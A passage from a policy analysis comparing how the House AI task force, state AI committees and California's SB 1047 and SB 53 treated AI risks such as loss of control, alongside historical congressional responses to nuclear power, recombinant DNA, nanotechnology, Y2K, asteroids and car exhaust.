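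Johnson and Jeffries mentioned no rule for settling disagreements when they released the report. The law firm DLA Piper called the report "consensus-driven" in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), and Lieu said that finding consensus across party lines "is not easy". It is therefore unclear how many people could block a sentence. If every member had a veto, 24 people could, but if the two co-chairs settled the difficult wording, perhaps only they could.

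The fifteen chapters cover government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy and data centers, small business, agriculture, health care, and financial services. Most of these are existing policy areas in which AI is a new element, and loss of control doesn't fall under any of them.

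| Risk | Chapter | Main recommendations | Furthest stage in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | None | None specific to it | Mentioned at most |
| Weapons | National security; open and closed systems | Evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; keep overseeing policy on autonomous weapons | Recommendation |
| Job loss | Education and the workforce | Expand training; monitor how labor law and AI adoption interact | Recommendation |
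| Energy use | Energy and data centers | Track and forecast data centers' power use; have the customers who benefit from new infrastructure pay most of its cost | Recommendation |
| Discrimination | Civil rights | Have people check highly consequential decisions; stop agencies from using AI in discriminatory ways | Recommendation |

A task force by itself can do no more than make recommendations. Members introduced more than 100 AI bills in that Congress, and most failed.

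The 24 task force members were not consistently vaguer than the four senators, although the earlier argument about the number of signatures suggested they would be. On discrimination, the senators mostly encouraged committees to "explore" unequal effects, whereas the task force members told agencies to protect people from them. The task force's recommendation about who pays for power lines and plants is also more definite than the senators' request to "mitigate where possible". It turns a diffuse side effect into a question about electricity bills, which members of both parties have reason to care about. On job loss, the two groups were about equally cautious.

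On loss of control, the House group did less than the Senate group, which had at least asked for an analysis of artificial general intelligence. The House members' standard of evidence is a better explanation for this than indifference, since two of them, Lieu and Don Beyer, had introduced a bill in 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. In its chapter on open and closed systems, the group found little evidence for restricting "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, and advised Congress to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats.

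Biological weapons meet this standard because people have used them, but a disaster caused by an AI system that escapes its operators' control does not, at least until one happens. A rule against acting on speculation therefore removes unprecedented risks more often than familiar ones, even though it seems neutral between subjects and members who disagree about nearly everything else can accept it. Jonathan Wiener's argument about uncommon disasters would predict this bias. The bias also counts against the idea that catastrophic risks would pass easily into bipartisan documents because neither party had taken a side on them.

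### Eighteen state committees

The state committees provide a larger sample. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up an AI committee and that 18 of these committees had published a report. They analyzed all 18, which ranged from 5 to 100 pages and mostly dated from 2023 or 2024.

They first compared how deeply the committees had discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health, education and government services. For each area in each report, they scored benefits and risks separately, giving 0 if the committee hadn't discussed them, 1 if it had mentioned them in passing, and 2 if it had discussed them substantively, such as in their own section or with several examples. With 18 reports, an area could total at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks.

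Benefits scored higher than risks, with totals of 30 to 21 in government services and 23 to 17 in health. In agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk. A statistical test across all the pairs of scores found that a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The result held when Migineishvili and colleagues accounted for the tendency of scores from the same state or area to be similar.

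However, the scoring may exaggerate the gap. The committees tended to describe benefits by area, such as earlier detection of disease, but often described risks in general terms, such as bias or misinformation. A page about biased algorithms that didn't mention hospitals would probably have added nothing to the risk score for health.

Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with those in the research literature. They used a database that sorts the risks named in 65 documents into 24 categories, the same ones that the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues later considered. Here a single mention of a risk was enough for a report to count:

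| Risk | Share of research documents | State reports (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 11 (61%) |
| Misinformation | 46% | 8 (44%) |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 9 (50%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 9 (50%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 8 (44%) |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 57% | 3 (17%) |
| Power centralization | 41% | 3 (17%) |
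| Environmental harm | 38% | 3 (17%) |
| Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 1 (6%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0 |

Migineishvili and colleagues write in their text that 13% of the 18 reports mentioned the weapons risk, but that can't be right, because two reports would be 11% and three would be 17%. Their table has 16%, which must be three reports, since they rounded other figures down in the same way.

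The first two rows are also broader than the rest, and a report is more likely to mention a broad category. Discrimination and toxicity, for instance, includes three narrower risks. But the contrast remains when all the categories are narrow. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the research documents and 61% of the reports, while AI pursuing its own goals appeared in 48% of the research documents and none of the reports.

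Migineishvili and colleagues used a loose test to decide which gaps were meaningful. It flagged five of the 24 categories, but chance alone could produce up to about five. The gaps for weapons and for AI pursuing its own goals are still too wide to dismiss as chance. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning AI pursuing its own goals, the probability that all 18 would leave it out is about 1 in 130,000.

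But the committees may have had good reasons to mention it less often. The researchers who built the database chose documents that classify AI risks, while the committees often had other purposes. Eleven of them listed economic growth among their aims, and ten listed better government operations. Oklahoma's report is a strategy for helping state agencies use AI, and Wisconsin's task force dealt with the workforce. An official deciding whether a chatbot should answer questions about driving licenses has little reason to discuss superhuman AI. States also leave most questions about weapons and national security to the federal government.

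These reasons explain why the committees would list fewer risks, but not why they chose the ones they did. They mentioned two risks clearly more often than the researchers did: lack of transparency and AI systems that work worse for some groups than for others. An agency could run into either problem when it buys software, and a committee can recommend a test or a disclosure for each. This fits Kingdon's account, in which problems are more likely to get attention when somebody has a remedy ready.

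Some non-catastrophic risks also received little attention. Environmental harm appeared in three of the 18 reports and loss of consensus reality in one, although the second is rare in the research literature too. Of the five risks that most concerned the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, only disinformation appeared in more than three reports.

The 18 committees probably left out the danger of AI pursuing its own goals because nobody asked most of them about it and few of the people they heard from brought it up, rather than because they each considered and suppressed it. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found a similar pattern in most states, with industry, government and academia more prominent than unions or community groups. Like the House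 task force, then, many state committees heard mainly from people who were building AI or thinking of buying it.

The committees also had trouble turning the risks they kept into proposals. Several struggled to define AI at all, and Oregon's committee was set up largely to agree on definitions. Georgia's committee told the legislature to continue "to monitor and update state law" without naming any law to update. Vermont's recommended no new regulations, and Connecticut's recommended a permanent advisory committee. Texas went furthest, proposing mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business. The state committees' wording resembled that of the four senators, although many of the committees didn't need to satisfy both parties in a closely divided chamber. A lack of expertise and time can lead to vague wording just as easily as the need to avoid a veto.

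### California after the veto

California is a useful test because it produced reports on AI under two different mandates. Its 2023 report, one of the 18, came from an executive order on the state's own use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, and covered the technology's benefits and risks. Like the other 17, it did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals. Its 2025 report covered the most advanced, or "frontier", models and treated loss of control as a serious possibility.

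Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, came between the two and would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Two of them, Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, were then serving on the House task force.

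Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and burden large ones used for harmless purposes. But he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act. The same day, he announced that three academics would help the state develop safeguards based on an analysis of frontier models and their risks. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

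The working group they led published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It took almost the opposite view of evidence from the House task force. Its members wrote that policymakers should consider harms that experts can foresee as well as those that have already happened, and noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Because tobacco and fossil fuel companies knew about dangers long before the public did, they concluded that governments should get information from AI companies early. They recommended public disclosure, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting accidents. They took no position on any particular bill.

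Scott Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, and he expanded it that summer in line with the report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. With this law, loss of control reached the state equivalent of enactment, the fifth stage of attention.

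California's SB 53 kept the risk but dropped much of the remedy. It has no shutdown requirement, compulsory outside audit or new liability for disasters. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies with revenues above $500 million that bear most of its duties. The senators' roadmap had kept several risks by asking for studies, while California kept one by requiring disclosure. Disclosure doesn't directly stop companies from releasing a dangerous model, but a company that breaks its published promises can face a penalty, whereas ignoring the roadmap breaks no law.

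One possible reason catastrophic risk stayed in is that the working group's leaders were experts who didn't need to face voters or protect a party's position. However, Newsom hadn't picked people who were sure to favor strict rules. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm academic researchers and smaller developers. Her earlier opposition makes the group's conclusions more persuasive, by Krehbiel's reasoning that agreement is more informative when it comes from people who might have been expected to disagree. The group's small size probably helped too, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the Senate group had only four leaders.

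Advances in AI are unlikely to explain why the working group and the House task force applied such different standards of evidence. The working group's members wrote in June 2025 that the evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown even since their March draft. But that draft already took both risks seriously, and it came only three months after the task force's report.

Of the possible explanations, the groups' mandates fit these cases best. Newsom asked about the risks of frontier models, so a report that left out catastrophes would have failed to answer him. The House leaders asked how to stay ahead and what guardrails might be appropriate, and many state officials asked how to use AI in government. In each case, the members mostly answered the question they had been given. Three cases can't settle whether the mandate was the cause, because membership changed along with it. The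 Senate's doomsday forum is also a partial exception, because it asked experts directly about doomsday risks and the senators still asked only for an analysis.

Newsom asked his question because the legislature had sent him SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, and he had to offer something in its place. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so the bill's supporters hadn't needed any Republican votes to pass it. In Congress, a similar bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate before a president had any reason to convene such a group.

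## When has Congress acted against a disaster that had not yet happened?

California legislated on AI catastrophes before one had happened. Jonathan Wiener's argument about uncommon disasters implies that legislators will seldom do this, because such a disaster has no victims to testify and no voters who remember it. Congress has faced the same choice before, when experts warned it of unprecedented disasters from nuclear power, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, the year 2000 computer fault and asteroids. The questions for each case are what people feared, whom Congress heard, which body handled the subject, what became law, and why.

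### Nuclear power

In 1946 people knew what an atomic bomb could do, but nobody had seen an accident at a nuclear power plant, because none had been built. That year Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to develop the technology, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party.

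The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one of the most powerful in congressional history. Every bill on atomic energy had to go to it, and for most of its life only the appropriations committees had any other say. It also controlled information about atomic energy. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but learned how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

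The committee was very good at reaching agreement. It sent the same report to both chambers, and from 1958 to 1977 only four of its annual authorization bills needed a conference between the House and Senate. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, said in 1960 that members made every effort to write reports "acceptable to all members". Agreement was easier because the members all wanted to develop nuclear power, and because anyone in Congress who might have disagreed lacked the information to do so. The rest of Congress usually saw one finished bill and no rival version.

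The joint committee wrote a law about a reactor disaster before one had happened. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident near a large city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and destroy about $7 billion in property, according to EBSCO. Power companies didn't want to build plants if they might have to pay for that. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, guaranteed money for victims and limited what the industry could owe them, according to the Department of Energy (2021).

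Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The total was 8% of the estimated property damage. The act reduced the companies' potential losses from an accident but did nothing to make one less likely. This was closer to what Wilson calls client politics than to foresight, because a small group of firms wanted the law and the taxpayers who would cover the government's share had little reason to notice.

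Congress turned to prevention later, after the joint committee had lost its monopoly. By the early 1970s, critics were objecting that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. Other committees could take up such complaints because the rules are looser for hearings without a bill than for legislation. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that ambitious chairs use these hearings to claim new subjects and to push a reluctant rival committee to act.

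Congress created a separate regulator for nuclear safety before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial plant. In October 1974, the House gave its Interior Committee the task of reviewing civilian nuclear programs. That fall, President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. Fear of accidents wasn't the only reason for the new regulator, because the oil embargo of 1973 had already given Congress a reason to reorganize the energy agencies.

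In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) described how they used an index of congressional hearings and decades of newspaper and magazine coverage to follow nuclear power and seven other issues. They found that hearings on nuclear power had mostly favored the industry but turned critical as more committees took up the subject. In a companion study, *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed several issues through the hearing process. They found that particular committees had a clear bias on an issue, and that new committees often moved in when people began to describe the issue differently.

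This evidence can't show whether committees become critical because they hear new evidence or because critics seek out committees that already agree with them. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, published in the AEI Journal on Government and Society in 1983, gives some support to the second explanation. It reported that hearings had multiplied and grown sharper, while surveys of regulators, congressional leaders and outside experts still found strong support for nuclear power. The journal came from a think tank that generally favored lighter regulation, but the argument doesn't depend on sharing its politics. If the tone of hearings can change that much while expert opinion changes little, then neither the friendly hearings of the 1950s nor the hostile ones of the 1970s were good evidence of how safe nuclear power was.

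### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 an international group met at the Asilomar conference center in California to write safety rules. Most were scientists, though lawyers, officials and journalists also attended.

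Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, complained that the people at Asilomar were "making public policy" "in private". Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection to the closed Insight Forums almost fifty years later. According to *Germ-Line Gene Editing*, Kennedy and two Republican senators introduced a bill in late 1975 to create a commission on scientific breakthroughs, including recombinant DNA, but it didn't become law.

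The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, acted faster. In June 1976 it issued guidelines that set a containment level for each kind of experiment and prohibited the ones it considered most dangerous. Laboratories that ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reported that other federal agencies adopted them and that most companies complied, although no law required it.

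The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, thought its own advisory committee made new regulatory machinery unnecessary, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In response to the charge of secrecy, he opened the committee's meetings to the public and had the transcripts published.

In early 1977 most people following the subject still expected a law, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on it within a few years. The House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) took up three bills at a hearing on March 17, with Fredrickson as the first witness. Congress, the White House, the NIH and most scientists agreed that the guidelines were sound and should cover private companies too. That is about as much agreement as a sponsor can hope for, but none of the bills passed.

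One obstacle to a federal law on recombinant DNA research was a dispute over whether local governments could set stricter rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and then adopted its own rules. Universities wanted one national standard. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978 that a Harvard lobbyist had drafted a version of the House bill at a senior Democrat's request. The committee's version had a strong clause overriding local rules. Kennedy's Senate bill had none, because he wanted local governments to be able to exceed the federal standard. Members of Congress who agreed about the danger could therefore still block each other over whether federal law should override local rules, much as they have since done over state AI laws.

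The scientists had also changed their minds. In the spring of 1977, Roy Curtiss, who had helped develop the guidelines, wrote to Fredrickson with evidence for relaxing them. Others who had helped create the rules concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

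Reason is a libertarian magazine that was unsympathetic to the bill, and the 137 scientists had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation of their own laboratories. Curtiss's letter is more persuasive because he was arguing against rules he had helped to create. The NIH later loosened the guidelines several times, and no outbreak is known to have come from this research. The episode is the best example of Krehbiel's benign explanation, in which a committee drops a risk that specialists have come to doubt. Members of Congress could also let the bills die without removing the safeguard, because the NIH guidelines stayed in force for most of the research.

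### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales of around a billionth of a meter. By 2003 people had two worries about it. One was that very small particles might be toxic in ways that the same material in bulk is not. The other came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that self-copying molecular machines might multiply out of control. Journalists called this the "gray goo" scenario, and it resembles some accounts of losing control of AI.

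On April 9, 2003, the House Science Committee held a hearing on the subject, which the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records. Its four witnesses were an unusually good panel for unusual worries:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and company founder, predicted that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. In his written statement, Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, argued that there was a "moral imperative" to continue the research.
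- Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, warned that ignorance about long-term costs "could cripple the field".
- Langdon Winner, a political scientist, said that people with worries about a new technology tend to speak later and more hesitantly than its promoters, as the Lifeboat Foundation recounts.
- Christine Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, which she had founded with Drexler. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), she told the committee that the subject might prove the hardest that policymakers would face in the coming decades.

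The hearing also covered H.R. 766, a bill to authorize up to $350 million for research at the National Science Foundation. The committee's Republican chair, Sherwood Boehlert, announced that day that the committee would mark up the bill after the Easter recess, according to *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The witnesses could therefore influence the bill's details but had little influence over the decision to spend the money.

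Boehlert said that nanotechnology would be neither the boon its enthusiasts promised nor the disaster its critics feared, and that "the truth will be in between", according to InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns*. This attitude suits bipartisan work and is a sensible way to begin a hearing, but it is a poor way to judge a particular danger. Self-replicating machines are either possible or not, and a position is no more likely to be right because it falls halfway between two witnesses.

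The bill included the risks as subjects for study and discussion. Winner had proposed panels of ordinary citizens to consider where the technology was going, and a month later NetFuture published his surprised report on how his "modest proposal" had fared. The final law, which President George W. Bush signed on December 3, 2003, lists citizens' panels among the ways to involve the public.

The House version of the nanotechnology bill provided for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's idea of building things molecule by molecule, was technically feasible. The final law kept a study but changed the phrase to "molecular self-assembly". This removed most of the question, because chemists already knew that self-assembly was possible. Soap molecules do it when they form a bubble. Supporters of Drexler's ideas blamed lobbying by the nanotechnology industry, which feared that science-fiction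 scenarios would frighten investors.

Another part of the same law still covered self-replicating machines, however. It also required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether the country needed standards for the responsible development of nanotechnology, including for "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and for the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The council delivered both studies in 2006 as part of a general review of the federal program. The reviewers found that nobody could yet reliably predict what building at the molecular scale could achieve, and they recommended funding experiments that might answer the question.

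Congress wrote no rules on self-replicating machines, and the subject faded from its agenda. That may well have been the right result, since many chemists doubted that such machines could work. On Krehbiel's account, Congress should have made a decision after it got its study, but it did not. It had also set no date or finding that would require it to return to the subject.

### The year 2000 computer fault

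Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. Nobody knew how much would break when the year 2000 began. In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, said he didn't know whether the problem would be "a bump in the road" or the cause of a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

Bennett had started by writing to regulators with Senator Alfonse D'Amato, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Twice in early 1997, they asked the six federal agencies that supervise banks and markets whether the agencies' own systems and the firms they regulated were ready. The Securities and Exchange Commission sent detailed plans, but others showed little more than a general awareness of the problem. These weak answers led Bennett to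 hold a hearing that July, after which Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, joined the effort.

In April 1998 the Senate set up a special committee on the Y2K problem, chaired by Bennett, with Dodd as vice-chair. It had seven regular members, four of them Republicans, and examined the economy sector by sector, from electric power to hospitals. Its first major report, in early 1999, found that national emergency planning was only beginning and that many corporate boards thought the problem was a technical matter beneath their attention. Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* quotes the committee's statement that talk of the death of civilization "has been greatly exaggerated" but that the problem was real.

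Congress produced more law on the Year 2000 computer problem, and more quickly, than on any of the other hazards. In October 1998 it passed an act that protected companies from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, to encourage them to share information. In the same month it provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs. In July 1999 it limited lawsuits over Year 2000 failures and gave companies time to fix a problem before a customer could sue. The House approved the final version of the 1999 law by 404 votes to 24 and the Senate by 81 to 18.

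The fixed date was a large part of why Congress acted on the Y2K problem. With most catastrophic risks, a senator can reasonably expect to retire before anything happens, but every senator elected in 1998 would still be in office on January 1, 2000. Nobody could put the problem off to the next Congress. The date also made members' actions traceable in Arnold's sense, because reporters would be looking for failures on a particular morning and asking who had known.

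The other advantage was that the losses would fall on particular organizations that could estimate them. A bank with bad software would lose its own customers' records, and those customers could sue. Insurers began to exclude the fault from business policies, which left companies to cover the losses themselves. Most firms therefore had a reason to pay for repairs before Congress acted, and the laws they wanted cost the Treasury little. Trial lawyers and some consumer groups objected to the limits on lawsuits, but Congress passed them by wide margins.

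The new year brought few serious failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because embarrassed organizations kept quiet. Skeptics pointed out that some countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also avoided disaster.

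Both sides have a point. American organizations found and fixed many real errors, but nobody can say what the country's roughly $100 billion in repairs prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Legislators who help prevent a disaster may therefore look as if they fell for a false alarm.

### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometer or more across would cause a global catastrophe if it hit the Earth. By a common estimate, one hits about every 500,000 years. At that rate, a senator who serves for 30 years has about one chance in 17,000 of seeing it happen. Nobody in the modern record had died in a large strike. On Wiener's account, Congress should not have taken up the subject.

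Congress took up the asteroid threat largely because of George Brown, a California Democrat who held a physics degree and chaired the House Science Committee in the early 1990s. Under his leadership Congress asked NASA to study the hazard in 1991, according to a NASA obituary. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, acknowledged that the yearly probability of an impact was extremely small but argued that the consequences justified a search for dangerous objects. At the existing rate, astronomers would have needed several centuries to find nearly all the large ones, but a network of new telescopes could do it in about 25 years.

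Congress could ask for a search for dangerous asteroids. A search needs no change in anyone's behavior, and it produces a result even if no asteroid ever hits Earth, because each orbit astronomers calculate either reveals a threat or rules one out.

Political conditions also became more favorable. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter. According to NASA's history of its search program, the event gave the effort "significant impetus". It was an unusual focusing event because it caused visible damage but had no victims. In 1998, Hollywood released two films about impacts, and that spring a short-lived prediction that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 made headlines.

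That May, the Republican Dana Rohrabacher opened a House hearing by praising Brown, by then in the minority, for his long effort to make the executive branch deal with asteroids. He criticized NASA for underfunding the search, according to *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*. He also saw commercial potential in asteroids, which companies might one day mine for metals. The five witnesses came from universities, research institutes and NASA. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometer across within ten years. NASA finished slightly late, at the end of 2010, on a budget of only about $4 million a year for most of that time.

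After Brown died in 1999, Rohrabacher and others gave his name to a bill that set a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. An object of that size could destroy a city or a region, though not a civilization. The House Committee on Science reported the bill to the House in June 2005 in *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005). It became law that December as part of a larger NASA bill, with a 15-year deadline.

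This time the mandate came without funding. In 2010 the National Research Council concluded that neither Congress nor the administration had sought money for the survey, according to Clark's *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate* (2010). In 2013 a much smaller object exploded over Russia, and flying glass hurt more than 1,000 people (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*). The survey's deadline passed in 2020, and astronomers had still found fewer than half of the objects by May 2025, when House members reviewed NASA's progress (House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics, *From Detection to Deflection*, 2025).

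So the hazard reached the fifth stage of attention, enactment, and then stalled. A statutory target without money doesn't pay for a telescope, but it is better than the roadmap's requests to "explore" because it gives later committees a number to ask NASA about.

### Comparing the five

| Hazard | Main body in Congress | What became law | Known deadline? | Did an agency want the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
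| Nuclear accident | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, then several committees | Compensation fund and liability limit (1957); separate safety regulator (1974) | No | Yes, but the agency also promoted reactors |
| Escaped recombinant organisms | House and Senate health subcommittees | Nothing specific | No | Yes, the NIH |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | House Science Committee | A study (2003) | No | No |
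| Year 2000 fault | Senate special committee | Protection for disclosure and repair money (1998); limits on lawsuits (1999) | Yes | Agencies had to fix their own systems |
| Asteroid impact | House Science Committee | Search target (2005), following an earlier directive (1998) | No | Only with prodding |

All five hazards had an inexpensive first step, which helped in several cases but doesn't explain why Congress acted on some hazards and dropped others. Congress could limit a company's liability, attach conditions to a grant, order a study, count asteroids, or protect a company that shares information, all without spending much or forbidding anything. It had more trouble with the second step. The safety regulator came 17 years after the liability limit, nothing followed the nanotechnology study, and the second asteroid search ran short of money.

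An agency that is eager to control a risk itself can make a law less likely. The NIH was the most eager of the agencies, and its guidelines already covered most of the danger, which weakened the case for legislation. NASA needed pushing, so Brown and Rohrabacher had a reason to put the target into statute. Congress passed no statute on recombinant DNA, but the case should still count as a success for anyone who cares only about whether the government controls a risk.

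The resistance each proposal met is a better guide to whether Congress acted. The asteroid proposals threatened no company's business. Power companies wanted the 1957 liability limit, and businesses wanted the 1999 limits on lawsuits. By contrast, universities and researchers fought the recombinant DNA bills, and the nanotechnology industry had reason to prefer a study of something harmless. The main exception is the nuclear regulator that Congress created in 1974 over the objections of some powerful defenders of the old arrangement. That took years of organized criticism and several rival committees.

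It also mattered whether experts agreed on the mechanism. Experts agreed that asteroids hit planets and that old software misread dates, so witnesses could focus on size and timing. They still disagreed about whether self-replicating machines were possible, and a committee that wants agreement will usually ask for a study at that point. Loss of control of AI has no fixed date, and the strongest remedies would fall on a few rich companies, so on those two counts it looks more like the hazards that Congress dropped.

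Five cases can't show that any of these features caused the result. If three hazards count as acted on and two as dropped, a feature unrelated to the outcome, with an even chance of being present in each case, would still match that split perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. Testing ten such features would give about a 48% chance of at least one perfect match. The split is also debatable, and moving the 1957 act or the NIH guidelines to the other side would change which features seem to matter.

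The cases also come from a calmer political period. Throughout the joint committee's 30 years, the same party controlled both the House and the Senate. All five are also cases that some member of Congress chose to examine. If a scientist warned of a sixth danger in 1975 and no chair would schedule a hearing, there is no transcript to compare with these.

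## When has Congress acted on harms spread thinly over many people?

Unlike asteroids and self-copying machines, car exhaust, greenhouse gases and the collection of personal data online were already affecting people everywhere when Congress discussed them. They mostly affected each person a little at a time, so few people had enough at stake to organize. Congress passed a strict law on car exhaust less than eleven months after the president asked for one. It passed a large climate law 34 years after a scientist's famous warning, and it has never passed a general law on online privacy.

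### Car exhaust

Congress had passed air pollution laws since 1955, but they were weak. The 1955 law was two pages long and funded research but imposed no requirements, according to *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis. Laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967 each gave the federal government a little more power but left most decisions to the states. The senator in charge was Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, who hadn't asked for the subject. "What the hell do I care about air coming from Maine?" he said. Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, had put him on the Public Works Committee as a punishment.

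According to the Wilson Quarterly, the main presidential candidates said almost nothing about the environment in 1968. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, filled the news in early 1969, and nearly one in ten Americans took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970. That year a Harris poll found that people considered pollution the most serious problem in their communities. In a 1971 poll for the White House, 45% wanted to shut down polluters even if many of their neighbors lost their jobs. The oil spill had nothing to do with cars, and people who breathed car exhaust in cities had no more reason to organize than before, but politicians could now gain by acting for them.

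Senator Edmund Muskie and President Richard Nixon both sought credit for fighting pollution. Muskie had become the Democrat most likely to run against Nixon in 1972. Nixon told an aide that nobody could "out-clean" Muskie, but he wanted a credible claim to the issue. In February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point plan that included national air quality standards. Muskie had opposed such standards two years earlier, warning of a federal "straitjacket". Then the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's researchers attacked Muskie's record. Their report also criticized Nixon, and Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) quotes its remark that the bandwagon was "the cheapest ride in town".

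The House passed a bill based on Nixon's plan in June. Muskie risked being overtaken by the president, so he proposed a stronger bill. His subcommittee dropped wording from a December 1969 draft that tied the rules to what was technically feasible. The new bill required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by roughly 90% by 1975, and it let citizens sue to enforce the law. Robert Griffin, a Republican from Michigan, the center of the car industry, asked whether the senators had held hearings on that deadline. Muskie said they hadn't, because the deadline was based on public health. The votes were 73 to 0 in the Senate and 374 to 1 in the House, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine.

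Daniels and colleagues cite the legal scholar Donald Elliott and his co-authors, who called this a "politicians' dilemma". Suppose both men preferred a moderate law. If either proposed one, the other could take over the issue by proposing a strict one, so each went further than he wanted. Consensus-building has the opposite effect, because each new signatory can take something out of a proposal.

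Agreement still played a part. The subcommittee worked behind closed doors, and by its staff's account lobbyists had little influence. Muskie stayed late to answer every member's objections. Most of the senators in the room had no record as environmentalists. The rivalry outside made a strict bill the starting point for their negotiations and made it politically risky to remove strict language.

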